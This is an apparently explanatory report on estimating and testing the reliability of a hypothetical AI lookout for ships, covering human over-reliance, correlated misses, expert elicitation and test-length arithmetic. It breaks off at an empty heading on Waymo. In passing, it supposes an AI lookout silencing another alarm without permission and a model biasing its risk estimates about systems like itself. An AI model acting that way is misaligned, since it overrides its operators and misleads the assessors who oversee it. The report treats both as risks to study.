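Participants seemed more sensitive to declines in the aid that was 75% reliable than in the one that was 90% reliable, partly because they were readier to report a decline even when there was none. The team's fitted model implies that, with no decline, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting one in the 75% aid by the end, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. With a 10-point drop from 90%, which doubles the number of errors, the chance of a report was about 14% after 20 screens and 94% after 100.

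These people had an easier job noticing a decline than a ship's officer would, because they knew one might come, they checked every output, and errors were common enough to count. Suppose an update raises the lookout's miss rate from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 1,000. Its reliability per encounter falls by 0.09 percentage points, and the expected number of misses in 100 encounters rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the officer would probably see no misses either way.

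### Why experience cannot reveal rare failures

Even 1,000 encounters without a miss are weak evidence, but an officer may feel that the lookout has proved itself after 200. A lookout with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the required bound, would have a 0.82 probability (0.999^200) of completing 200 encounters without a miss, compared with 0.98 for one that just met the bound. The clean run is only 1.2 times as likely with the acceptable lookout as with the unacceptable one, so it should barely raise the officer's confidence.

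The forty officers in the trial would not do much better individually. If each had 200 encounters with the 1-in-1,000 lookout, about 33 would see no misses. The other seven would see at least one, which is a miss rate at least five times the true one. Pooling their records would help, and a later section works out how much testing the bound requires.

Even a very long career might not be enough if people learn as the students did. An officer who follows the slow delta rule, with its 3% adjustment, and is almost certain that the lookout never fails would raise the estimated miss rate to 3 in 100 after one miss. The estimate would fall to 1 in 1,000 after 112 clean encounters and reach the required bound after 187, although nothing about the lookout had changed. This example applies the model well outside the 5% to 70% error rates on which it was built. Still, anyone who gives most weight to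 recent events will have trouble estimating the rate of something that happens once in several years.

### Over-reliance and under-use

Misjudging an aid's reliability makes a ship less safe only if it affects what people do. Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output, or its lack of output, when it is wrong. Under-use means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students tended to accept advice when they rated the adviser's reliability above their confidence in their own classification, so misjudging either could lead to a bad decision. After a period of low reliability, students' acceptance of advice no longer matched their estimates of the adviser's reliability.

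*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of firmly worded answers. It multiplied this rate by each model's rate of overconfidence to estimate the probability that a person would rely on a firmly worded answer that was wrong. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so relying on firm wording can be much more dangerous with one model than with another.

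People who can check an AI's answers do not always do so. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions each and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search elsewhere, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did, and the choice depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as prior trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot wrote in a warm style. The stakes were only ten pence a question, so officers on watch might check more, although they might also check less over months of use.

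Drivers may not notice their own loss of attention. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving.

Under-use of aids gets less publicity than over-use, but it can also do harm. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, had 127 people detect signals with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their results with the best possible use of the aid. Participants always fell short of that standard, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. This suggests that improving an aid may not improve safety by the same amount. *Decision-making efficiency with aided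 information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids, possibly because they expect perfection and then overreact to an error. It also cites evidence that an aid below about 70% to 75% reliability can leave people worse off than having none, so ignoring a poor aid may be sensible.

### Do a person and an AI together miss 6%?

Advocates of imperfect AI point out that it works alongside a person. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an AI need not meet an accuracy threshold by itself if it catches hazards that people overlook. In one example, from laboratory safety, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, so 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both.

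That multiplication is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the person missed it. In general, the joint miss rate is the person's miss rate times the AI's miss rate among the hazards that the person missed. The figures of 80% and 70% are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0%, if the AI catches every hazard the person misses, to 20%, the person's own miss rate, if it catches none of them.

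At sea there is an obvious reason to expect shared misses, which is that fog hides things from both eyes and cameras. Suppose a fifth of hazards occur in fog:

| Conditions | Share of hazards | Officer misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Fog | 20% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 12% |

The overall miss rates are the same as in Radpour's example, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather, but the joint miss rate is 12%, double the advertised figure. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors and on people acting on the AI's prompts, and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case. But Radpour also asserts that an advisory AI's errors are largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention. The fact that an AI doesn't get tired supports this for some misses, but not for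 those where neither the person nor the AI can see the hazard, such as a half-sunken container.

Using the AI can also change the officer's own detection rate of 80%. If the officer relaxes and finds only 50% of hazards, the officer and the AI together will miss 15%, assuming their misses are independent, which is still better than the officer's original 20%. An officer who stops looking and waits for alerts will miss 30%, which is worse than having no AI. Under-use also reduces the benefit. An officer who keeps watching properly but dismisses a quarter of the correct alerts about hazards they have not seen will miss 9.5%.

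Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that a person with AI can do better than a person alone, but it does not establish that their errors are independent. To test independence on the ship, assessors would need to score the officer and the lookout on the same hazards. If the officer missed 200 out of 1,000, the assessors would count how many of those 200 the lookout also missed. A count of 60 would match the 6% claim, and 120 would match the foggy example. They would also have to score the officer with the lookout switched on, since its presence may change how the officer keeps watch. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* recommends testing people and AI together on increasingly difficult challenges, because an average improvement can hide rare but severe failures.

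The assumption of independence matters even more at the lookout's required bound. If the lookout misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and an officer independently misses 1 in 100, together they miss 1 in a million. If the officer instead misses half of the hazards the lookout misses, together they miss 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times as many.

### What operators know better than a test team

Officers see too few rare failures to estimate their rates, which takes thousands of encounters, but their accounts of how a system fails are still useful because one encounter is enough to show that a failure can happen. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) quotes bridge officers from a large international survey. One said that current systems have too many unreliable sensors to run without supervision, and others expected crews to become less alert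 as automation increased. The same officers rely on existing automation such as advanced autopilots, so their doubts reflect more than a dislike of machines. Their complaints about current sensors are based on daily use, but their views on fully autonomous ships are predictions.

An officer might know that low sun on wet glass blinds the port camera for twenty minutes on a winter morning, or that the lookout confuses a certain kind of fishing float with a gull.

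Officers also know the workarounds, which can make a system's records look better than its performance. Suppose crews have learned to change course early near a fishing ground because the lookout's alerts there come late. They then never come within half a nautical mile of the fishing boats, so under their definition the assessors count no encounters and no misses. That stretch of water looks safe in the log, and only the crews know that they are compensating for the late alerts.

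Near misses are the part of an officer's experience most likely to provide evidence about failures too rare to see. Suppose, for illustration, that alerts which beat the six-minute deadline by less than thirty seconds are twenty times as common as misses. With a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, an officer would see about four such alerts in 200 encounters, but probably no misses. Engineers would have to measure the real ratio before drawing any conclusion about the miss rate, but an officer's report of four uncomfortably late alerts would give them a starting point.

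## How expert estimates are elicited and combined

Operators can report how the lookout fails, but until the trial has logged many encounters, someone has to estimate how often it fails. The shipping line could ask one respected engineer, or it could run a structured elicitation, in which several experts answer the same question in a fixed format. An analyst then records and combines their answers so that other people can check them. Assessors can use the combined estimate alone when they have no data, or update it later with test results.

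### Defining the quantity and choosing the experts

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) separates three roles. The decision-maker owns the problem, the experts give their own assessments, and the analyst chooses the experts, writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers.

"What is the lookout's miss rate?" is too vague a question. As Bedford and colleagues point out, reliability depends on manufacture, use, maintenance and later modifications as well as on design, so two experts may disagree only because they assume different conditions, such as daily or monthly cleaning of the camera lens. It may make no sense to put a probability on the cleaning schedule, because the company decides it. The analyst should fix such choices in the question, or ask about each one separately. A better question, which someone with enough ships and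 time could answer by observation, is: "If version 3.1 runs on our North Sea routes with daily lens cleaning, in what proportion of encounters will it miss the hazard?"

Asking for a proportion also avoids a problem with small counts. Suppose an expert expects 1 miss in 10,000 encounters and must also give a lower figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below. The only lower count is zero, which doesn't work because the true value cannot be negative.

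Experts' credentials are a poor guide to their accuracy, so analysts often look for people with varied backgrounds instead. For the lookout, they might invite a ship's captain, a radar engineer and a computer vision researcher. Bedford and colleagues list four common biases to guard against. Experts may have a stake in the answer, make inconsistent calculations, stay too close to an earlier figure (anchoring), or overestimate how likely memorable events are (availability). Training and careful questions can reduce the last two, but an expert employed by the lookout's developer will still have a stake in the answer, which the analyst should record.

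### Training and first answers

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a set of procedures, templates and software for eliciting a probability distribution from a small group. A facilitator first trains the experts on subjects that none of them knows well, such as how many medals various countries will win at a future games. The experts then turn to the real question, working privately at first. Each gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median (the true value is equally likely to be above or below it) and the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes makes it harder for an expert to pick a favourite number and just add a small margin on either side.

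*Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a new factory product. An analyst judged that a batch of 1,000 items would contain between 1 and 100 defective ones. The analyst set the median at 13, being equally willing to bet on either side of it, and the quartiles at 5 and 27. Software then fits a curve to such answers, and the facilitator tells the expert some of what the curve implies.

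The example also shows why that last step matters. Hicks and colleagues report the fitted curve as a beta distribution with parameters 0.80 and 3.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. This curve has an average of 18% defective, although the analyst had called anything above 10% implausible. The same curve fits the answers well on a scale from 0 to 0.1, so the printed scale is probably a mistake, and reading the average back to the analyst would have revealed it.

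In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. The analyst then rescales every interval to the same confidence level, usually 90%. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 misses in 100,000 encounters, with a range of 10 to 50 and 60% confidence. The analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 90/60, which gives a 90% interval of 5 to 65. For rare failures, this calculation can produce a negative rate, which the analyst has to correct.

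### Exchanging reasons and combining answers

The methods differ most in what happens after the first answers.

| Step | SHELF | IDEA | Delphi | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Bounds, median and quartiles, in private | Range, best guess and confidence, in private | Ratings or numbers with written reasons, usually anonymous | Three quantiles for each question, including test questions |
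| Exchange of reasons | Meeting led by a facilitator | One discussion led by a facilitator | Experts read each other's answers and reasons | None in the basic method |
| Revision | The group agrees on new values | Each expert revises once, in private | Each expert may revise over several rounds | None |
| Combination | One distribution agreed by the group | Usually an equal-weight average | A summary of the final round | An average weighted by performance on the test questions |

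Experts in a SHELF group may never fully agree, so the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A captain who isn't persuaded by a radar engineer's argument, for example, can accept that the observer would give it some weight. This makes agreement easier, but a dominant speaker can still sway the group. IDEA and Delphi don't require experts to agree.

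The Delphi method suits large, scattered groups. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read each other's reasons and change their ratings. On average, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. The team warns that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Several rounds of revision can remove misunderstandings, but the ratings still depend on existing observations.

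All the methods leave a written record. It should contain the experts' first answers, their reasons for any changes, the conditions they assumed and the final distribution, so that a later assessor can tell which answers a new version of the lookout has made obsolete.

### The mathematics of Cooke's method

Of the four methods, only Roger Cooke's, set out in 1991, always tests the experts. They answer seed questions whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For the lookout, one might be about the miss rate of an older radar alarm in unpublished fleet records. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) prefer seed questions that call for predictions in the experts' own field, but acknowledge that analysts usually have to settle for past data or a neighbouring subject. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day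 workshop, up from the eight to ten advised earlier.

For every question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, values that the truth has those chances of falling below. The three numbers create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these target shares *p*, the observed shares *s*, and the number of seed questions *N*. The analyst computes

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

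which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. It approximates the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a high score is good.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormously wide intervals, so the method also rewards precision. The analyst takes a range that covers every expert's quantiles, and the true answer if there is one, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range that a bin occupies, the information score is

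*I* = the sum over the four bins of *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

which rises as an expert's distribution becomes more concentrated. When the answers span more than about four powers of ten, Hanea and Nane advise measuring the range on a logarithmic scale.

Each expert's weight *w* is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that the analyst normally chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution its own best score on the seed questions. The combination is a linear pool. If *F*₁(*x*) is the first expert's probability that the miss rate is at most *x*, the pool's probability is

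*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*x*)

and so on for larger groups. With equal weights this is a simple average.

A logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probability densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) warns that if one expert gives a value zero probability, so does the pool. One engineer who ruled out every miss rate above 1 in 10,000 could therefore override everyone else's concern that the rate is higher, which is undesirable in a safety assessment.

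### Three experts and one lookout

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate the lookout's miss rate. All the figures are invented. The information scores come from the lookout question itself, a common variant called item weighting. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the miss rate | Seed answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
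|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 1 in 100,000; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 100 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Radar engineer | 1 in 100,000; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1,000 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 43% |
| Vision researcher | 1 in 10 million; 1 in 1 million; 1 in 100,000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.006 | 0.75 | 0% |

For the captain, *T* = 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)), or about 0.89, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The vision researcher gave precise answers, but half of the true seed values fell outside the researcher's 90% intervals, four of them above the upper bound. Even without the cut-off, the researcher's weight would be below 1%.

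With equal weights, the pooled estimate gives a 58% probability that the lookout meets the required bound of 1 in 10,000, with a median miss rate of about 1 in 22,000. More than half of that 58% comes from the vision researcher, whose seed answers suggest a habit of underestimating. With performance weights, the probability falls to 37% and the median rises to about 1 in 4,000. The choice of weights determines whether the lookout seems more likely than not to meet the bound, but neither probability is high enough to justify putting it into service.

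The two remaining weights look more exact than they are. Hanea and Nane give the same pair of calibration scores, 0.83 and 0.39, to two imaginary experts whose answers differ only in four medians, and conclude that both are well calibrated. If the analyst treated the captain and the engineer as equally calibrated, their weights would be 39% and 61%, and the probability of meeting the bound would be 41%. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, far more than any captain will agree to make.

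Related seed questions can also make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. If all ten concern the same unusually foggy winter, one surprise can push most of the true answers above everyone's upper quantiles. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The analyst for the lookout should draw seed questions from different seasons, routes and kinds of equipment.

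### Does structure improve the estimates?

The closest test to the lookout's case was done for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to forecast losses of an aircraft, code-named Skua, that its forces had never flown. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, combined IDEA with Cooke's scoring to make the forecasts. Experts had to adjust foreign experience to Australian conditions. In a typical question, they had to suppose that a foreign air force lost a given number of Skuas through inexperienced aircrew, and estimate how many Australia would lose from a fleet of the same size.

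The team invited 113 people, and 20 completed both rounds. These 20 experts answered 17 such questions and 15 seed questions by email, discussed the answers in two-day workshops and then revised them privately. Eleven had looked up or already knew the answer to at least one seed question, so the main analysis covers the other nine. It uses 14 seed questions because two turned out to be equivalent.

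In the first round, the typical expert's 90% intervals contained the true value for 5 of the 14 seed questions, or 36%. The equal-weight pool's intervals contained it for 13, or 93%, partly because they were about twice as wide. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted which experts would do well, though nine people are too few to settle that.

Performance weighting produced narrower intervals than equal weighting, and they still contained 13 of the 14 answers. After discussion, the intervals of eight of the nine experts typically contained two or three more true answers. But discussion slightly lowered the overall scores of the performance-weighted pools, because their distributions became less concentrated. The pools also scored lower on Cooke's calibration measure for containing 13 answers, because the highest possible score on 14 questions goes to intervals that contain 12,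 though a safety assessor might well prefer the extra caution.

The largest gain therefore came from the easiest step, asking several people and averaging their answers. The evidence for performance weights is weaker because the team scored the combined estimates on the same seed questions it had used to set the weights.

Other studies have also found that individual experts are often overconfident. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. *Expert Elicitation: Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts' Judgments* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 later applications and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Overall, combined estimates were more accurate and more informative when experts were weighted by performance than when they were weighted equally.

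Researchers disagree about how to judge the pools. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons by Cooke and Louis Goossens for scoring pools with Cooke's own formula and for scoring them on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Analysts can partly avoid the second problem by using some seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the pool. Williams and colleagues used different scoring rules in an elicitation for a trial of a motor neurone disease test. Equal weights, Cooke's method and SHELF all beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. Because this was a single elicitation, it is stronger evidence for using a group than for any one way of combining the answers.

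### When confidence rises faster than validity

A regulator may trust a chart of weighted distributions more than one engineer's guess simply because the chart looks more scientific. Rae and Alexander (2017) review evidence from several disciplines in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* and argue that using experts, groups and formal techniques can raise confidence in a safety estimate more than it raises the estimate's validity.

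Rae and Alexander accept that experts may predict well when they understand a local physical mechanism, as when a radar engineer predicts how heavy rain will weaken an echo. But people become good at forecasting only if they find out whether their forecasts were right, and nobody gets regular feedback on failures that happen once in many years. Rae and Alexander conclude that when an expert estimates a failure rate too low to demonstrate, the estimate is in practice an endorsement of the design and the way it was developed.

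They also accept that averaging usually helps, but explain that a group gains nothing from it when its members share one mistaken belief about the lookout. If two experts guess 2 and 10 misses in 10,000 encounters and the truth is 5, their errors are 3 and 5, but the average guess of 6 is wrong by only 1. If the truth is 20, both guesses are too low. Their errors are 18 and 10, and the average guess is wrong by 14, the same as the average of their errors.

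They criticise elaborate mathematics most sharply. They cite a review that found more than thirty papers on maritime accidents in which researchers fed expert opinions into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Most of the papers claimed greater objectivity or less bias, but none offered evidence of greater accuracy.

Defenders of structured elicitation reply that decision-makers will use expert judgement anyway, so the method should be compared with an unrecorded guess. Hemming and colleagues argue that seed questions at least provide an empirical check, which most elicitations lack. They add that the workshops recorded more than 207 factors that might raise or lower aircraft losses, which engineers could investigate whatever they thought of the final numbers.

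Cooke has also answered the objection that good performance on seed questions may not carry over to the real question. In Rae and Alexander's account of the exchange, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that someone with little knowledge of the field but a good feel for probabilities could outscore a real expert. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward this skill, and that there is no reason to think it fails to carry over.

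Cooke's reply is reasonable when the seed questions resemble the target. It is less convincing for the lookout if the seeds are about harbour traffic and rainfall, because someone can judge those well and still have no sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Seeds about the miss rates of older alarms, measured across whole fleets, would be a much better test. The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. In Hemming's study, a simple average had already captured 13 of the 14 true answers, which is compatible with Rae and Alexander's advice to keep the combination simple.

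### What is harder with AI

Fleet records of older alarms may not help much, because a conventional radar alarm does not fail in the same way as a neural network. An expert who is well calibrated on radar alarms may be badly wrong about a neural network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this shortage of past cases, among other problems. The workshop dealt with catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and nothing like the events the experts wanted to predict had ever happened. The lookout's assessors are better off because they can count misses, but they too have few comparable systems with known long-run failure rates.

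AI systems also change quickly. The Skua experts had two and a half weeks to answer the first round, and the workshops came later, so a developer could release a new version of the lookout in that time. Most workshop participants thought that estimates should be revised when the evidence changes substantially, and not only on fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each estimate so that people can see which assumptions a change has undermined. If an update alters only how the lookout handles radar echoes, the analyst could ask the experts the radar questions again and keep their answers about lens cleaning, provided that tests show the camera system behaves as before.

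The workshop participants thought meaningful estimates require people who know both the field and the AI model well, but considered such people very rare. On the lookout's panel, the captain knows how fog affects a crossing, while the vision researcher knows how it affects a neural network. This favours SHELF or IDEA over Cooke's basic method, because they let the two experts share what they know before giving their final estimates.

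Participants at the workshop also discussed superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about public events. Some thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions, but others doubted they could do so on highly technical ones. Rae and Alexander had raised a similar doubt, suggesting that superforecasters may succeed partly because they follow the news closely.

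Language models could be cheaper substitutes for human experts, and analysts can question them as often as they like. Jackson and colleagues describe promising work in which estimates from simulated experts correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known values. But a high correlation is not enough to assess the lookout. If a model's estimates were always ten times too low, they could correlate perfectly with the true miss rates, yet a lookout that misses 1 hazard in 1,000 would pass because its estimated rate would be 1 in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues also cite research in which language models gave inconsistent answers from one model to another and favoured situations well represented in their training data. Those situations are unlikely to include unlit fishing boats in a small strait.

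Asking several models may not help much, because models that learned from similar text could all err in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel their errors. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity when AI models estimate the risks of systems like themselves, because a capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may also distrust an estimate from a language model even if it is as accurate as a human one.

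An analyst could at least test the models on seed questions, as Cooke's method requires for people. The questions would have to be about events that had not yet happened, because a language model may have read any answer published before its training ended. Hemming and colleagues excluded eleven people who had seen some of the answers.

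## What testing and operating records can demonstrate

The three experts on the lookout's panel gave median estimates of the miss rate that ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A test could show which expert was closest, but when failures are rare, it takes a long time to observe enough of them to estimate the rate.

### How long a clean test must be

Suppose the lookout misses a proportion *p* of hazards and that encounters are independent. Its chance of getting through one encounter without a miss is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting through *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The assessors want a test that an inadequate lookout would rarely pass. If *C* is the confidence they require, they need

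(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the test length is about 3/*p*. Demonstrating the required bound of 1 in 10,000 takes exactly 29,956 encounters without a miss at 95% confidence, and about 46,000 at 99%.

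If the forty officers in the trial had 200 encounters each, the trial would cover 8,000 encounters. No misses in 8,000 encounters would support a miss rate of at most about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence, but would support the required bound with only 55% confidence. One ship would take 15 years to reach 30,000 encounters. The full fleet of 500 would take 11 days, but the company would first have to install the lookout on every ship, and the test is meant to help it decide whether to do that.

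A test that allows no misses can also fail a good system. A lookout that misses only 1 hazard in 100,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 30,000 encounters. Assessors can account for this by planning a longer test that allows a miss or two.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a lookout ten times better than the bound passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
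| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

They have to choose the row before testing starts. If they extend the test each time the lookout misses something, an inadequate lookout will have more than a 5% chance of passing.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that a lookout that misses at least 1 hazard in 10,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a lookout which has passed is inadequate can be much higher. Suppose developers submit 1,000 lookouts, of which 990 miss slightly more than 1 hazard in 10,000 and 10 miss only 1 in 100,000. About 50 of the inadequate lookouts and 7 of the good ones would pass, so nearly nine in ten of those that passed would be inadequate. To work out this probability for a particular lookout, assessors need some view, before the test, of how good it is likely to be. That view can also shorten the testing, as the next section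 explains.

The confidence applies to one attempt. If a developer tests five inadequate versions, there is up to a 23% chance that at least one will have a clean run, which the developer could then submit. A clean run also doesn't show that the miss rate is close to 1 in 10,000, since the rate could be far lower.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If nobody died, the result would show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was below the human average. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

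### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The target in civil aviation rules is no more than about one catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 34 years for ten thousand copies running continuously.

In 1993, two papers argued that software engineers could not get around the limits of testing. One of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that someone with no useful prior knowledge who sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give only about even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. Engineers can fix the faults that testing reveals, but the most common faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one removes a smaller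 share of the failure rate. Good development practice and experience with similar programs also help, but Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence that either could support a claim thousands of times stronger than the test results.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concentrated on redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion hours. Engineers could verify each program's failure rate in a few months or less. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. Checking that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the complete system. Radpour's calculation for a person and an AI also assumes that their failures are independent.

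Testing could readily establish the lookout's bound. If a regulator allowed only 1 miss in 10 million, the whole fleet would have to run for 30 years without a miss to demonstrate that rate. These arguments show a limit on what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, but they do not show that such reliable systems cannot exist.

### Four assumptions that AI strains

The calculation treats all 30,000 encounters as trials of one unchanged system. If the developer updates the lookout halfway through, the new version has only 15,000 failure-free encounters, which support a bound of 1 in 5,000. Software companies may update an AI system many times a year, and some systems can modify themselves. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change a system makes to itself as a repair, with a version number and its own independent tests.

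Test conditions must also be representative of service, and people are poor judges of which conditions will be hard for a machine. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, says about 95% of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for a human (quoted in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). A captain who designed the lookout's test around difficult crossings might therefore leave out the ordinary ones where it fails.

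It is doubtful that the lookout's misses are independent when every ship runs the same software. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many driverless taxis stopped at once and blocked junctions across the city. If the lookout's misses come in pairs, 30,000 encounters without a miss give only 78% confidence in the bound, and the assessors need 60,000 for 95%.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the recordings reveal only half the misses, 30,000 apparently clean encounters support a bound of 1 in 5,000. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that disengagement records omit dangerous driving that nobody interrupted. For systems that generate their own reasoning, they also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, but a log of right and wrong answers would record it as a success.

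### Finding failures faster

Reliability engineers have long had methods for getting more information from a test than a count of failure-free runs provides. Pan and colleagues adapt several of these methods to AI.

Failure mode and effects analysis starts before testing. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, with the likely causes, the signs that would reveal each failure and the controls that would limit the harm. Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels: technical components, the loop in which the system senses and acts, the conduct of an AI agent, and the network or organisation around it. For the lookout, a component failure might be a camera model that does not recognise a half-sunken container. The loop could fail if the software detected the container but waited too long for radar to confirm it. The lookout's conduct would be at fault if it silenced another alarm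 without permission. At the network level, one bad position feed might mislead every ship in the fleet. Engineers can use the list to decide what to test and what to log, but it contains no failure rates.

Accelerated testing produces failures sooner by running more cases per day, feeding in corrupted or deliberately misleading data, or imposing harsh conditions such as bad weather and broken tools. To estimate the failure rate in service from the results, engineers need to know how often those conditions occur there. Suppose the lookout misses 12 hazards in 2,000 encounters with fog and salt on the lens. If 1% of real encounters happen in such conditions, these misses alone contribute 0.6 per 10,000 encounters overall, more than half the allowance. If the true share is 2%, they contribute 1.2 per 10,000 and the lookout fails.

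Engineers use reliability growth analysis to check whether repairs are working. Pan and colleagues looked for trends in the Californian road tests, where four companies' self-driving cars had 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. Cruise's rate per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Zoox's was flat. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for that extra variation, the decline could not be distinguished from no change.

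A falling rate of minor failures is weak evidence about severe ones. In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise car, which then pulled over to the kerb and dragged the person about 20 feet. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements, in which the automated driving system is switched off during a test, with collisions unless the analysis models how severe each event was.

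After approval, engineers monitor the system in the field to check whether the test results still hold. They watch for changes in its inputs, overrides by its users and rising numbers of faults, and they log the exposure (miles, hours or encounters) with the software version. A formal system for reporting failures links each one to a cause and a repair, so that engineers can compare the failure rate before and after each repair. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues found no public field records detailed enough to estimate a failure rate.

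### Waymo's record

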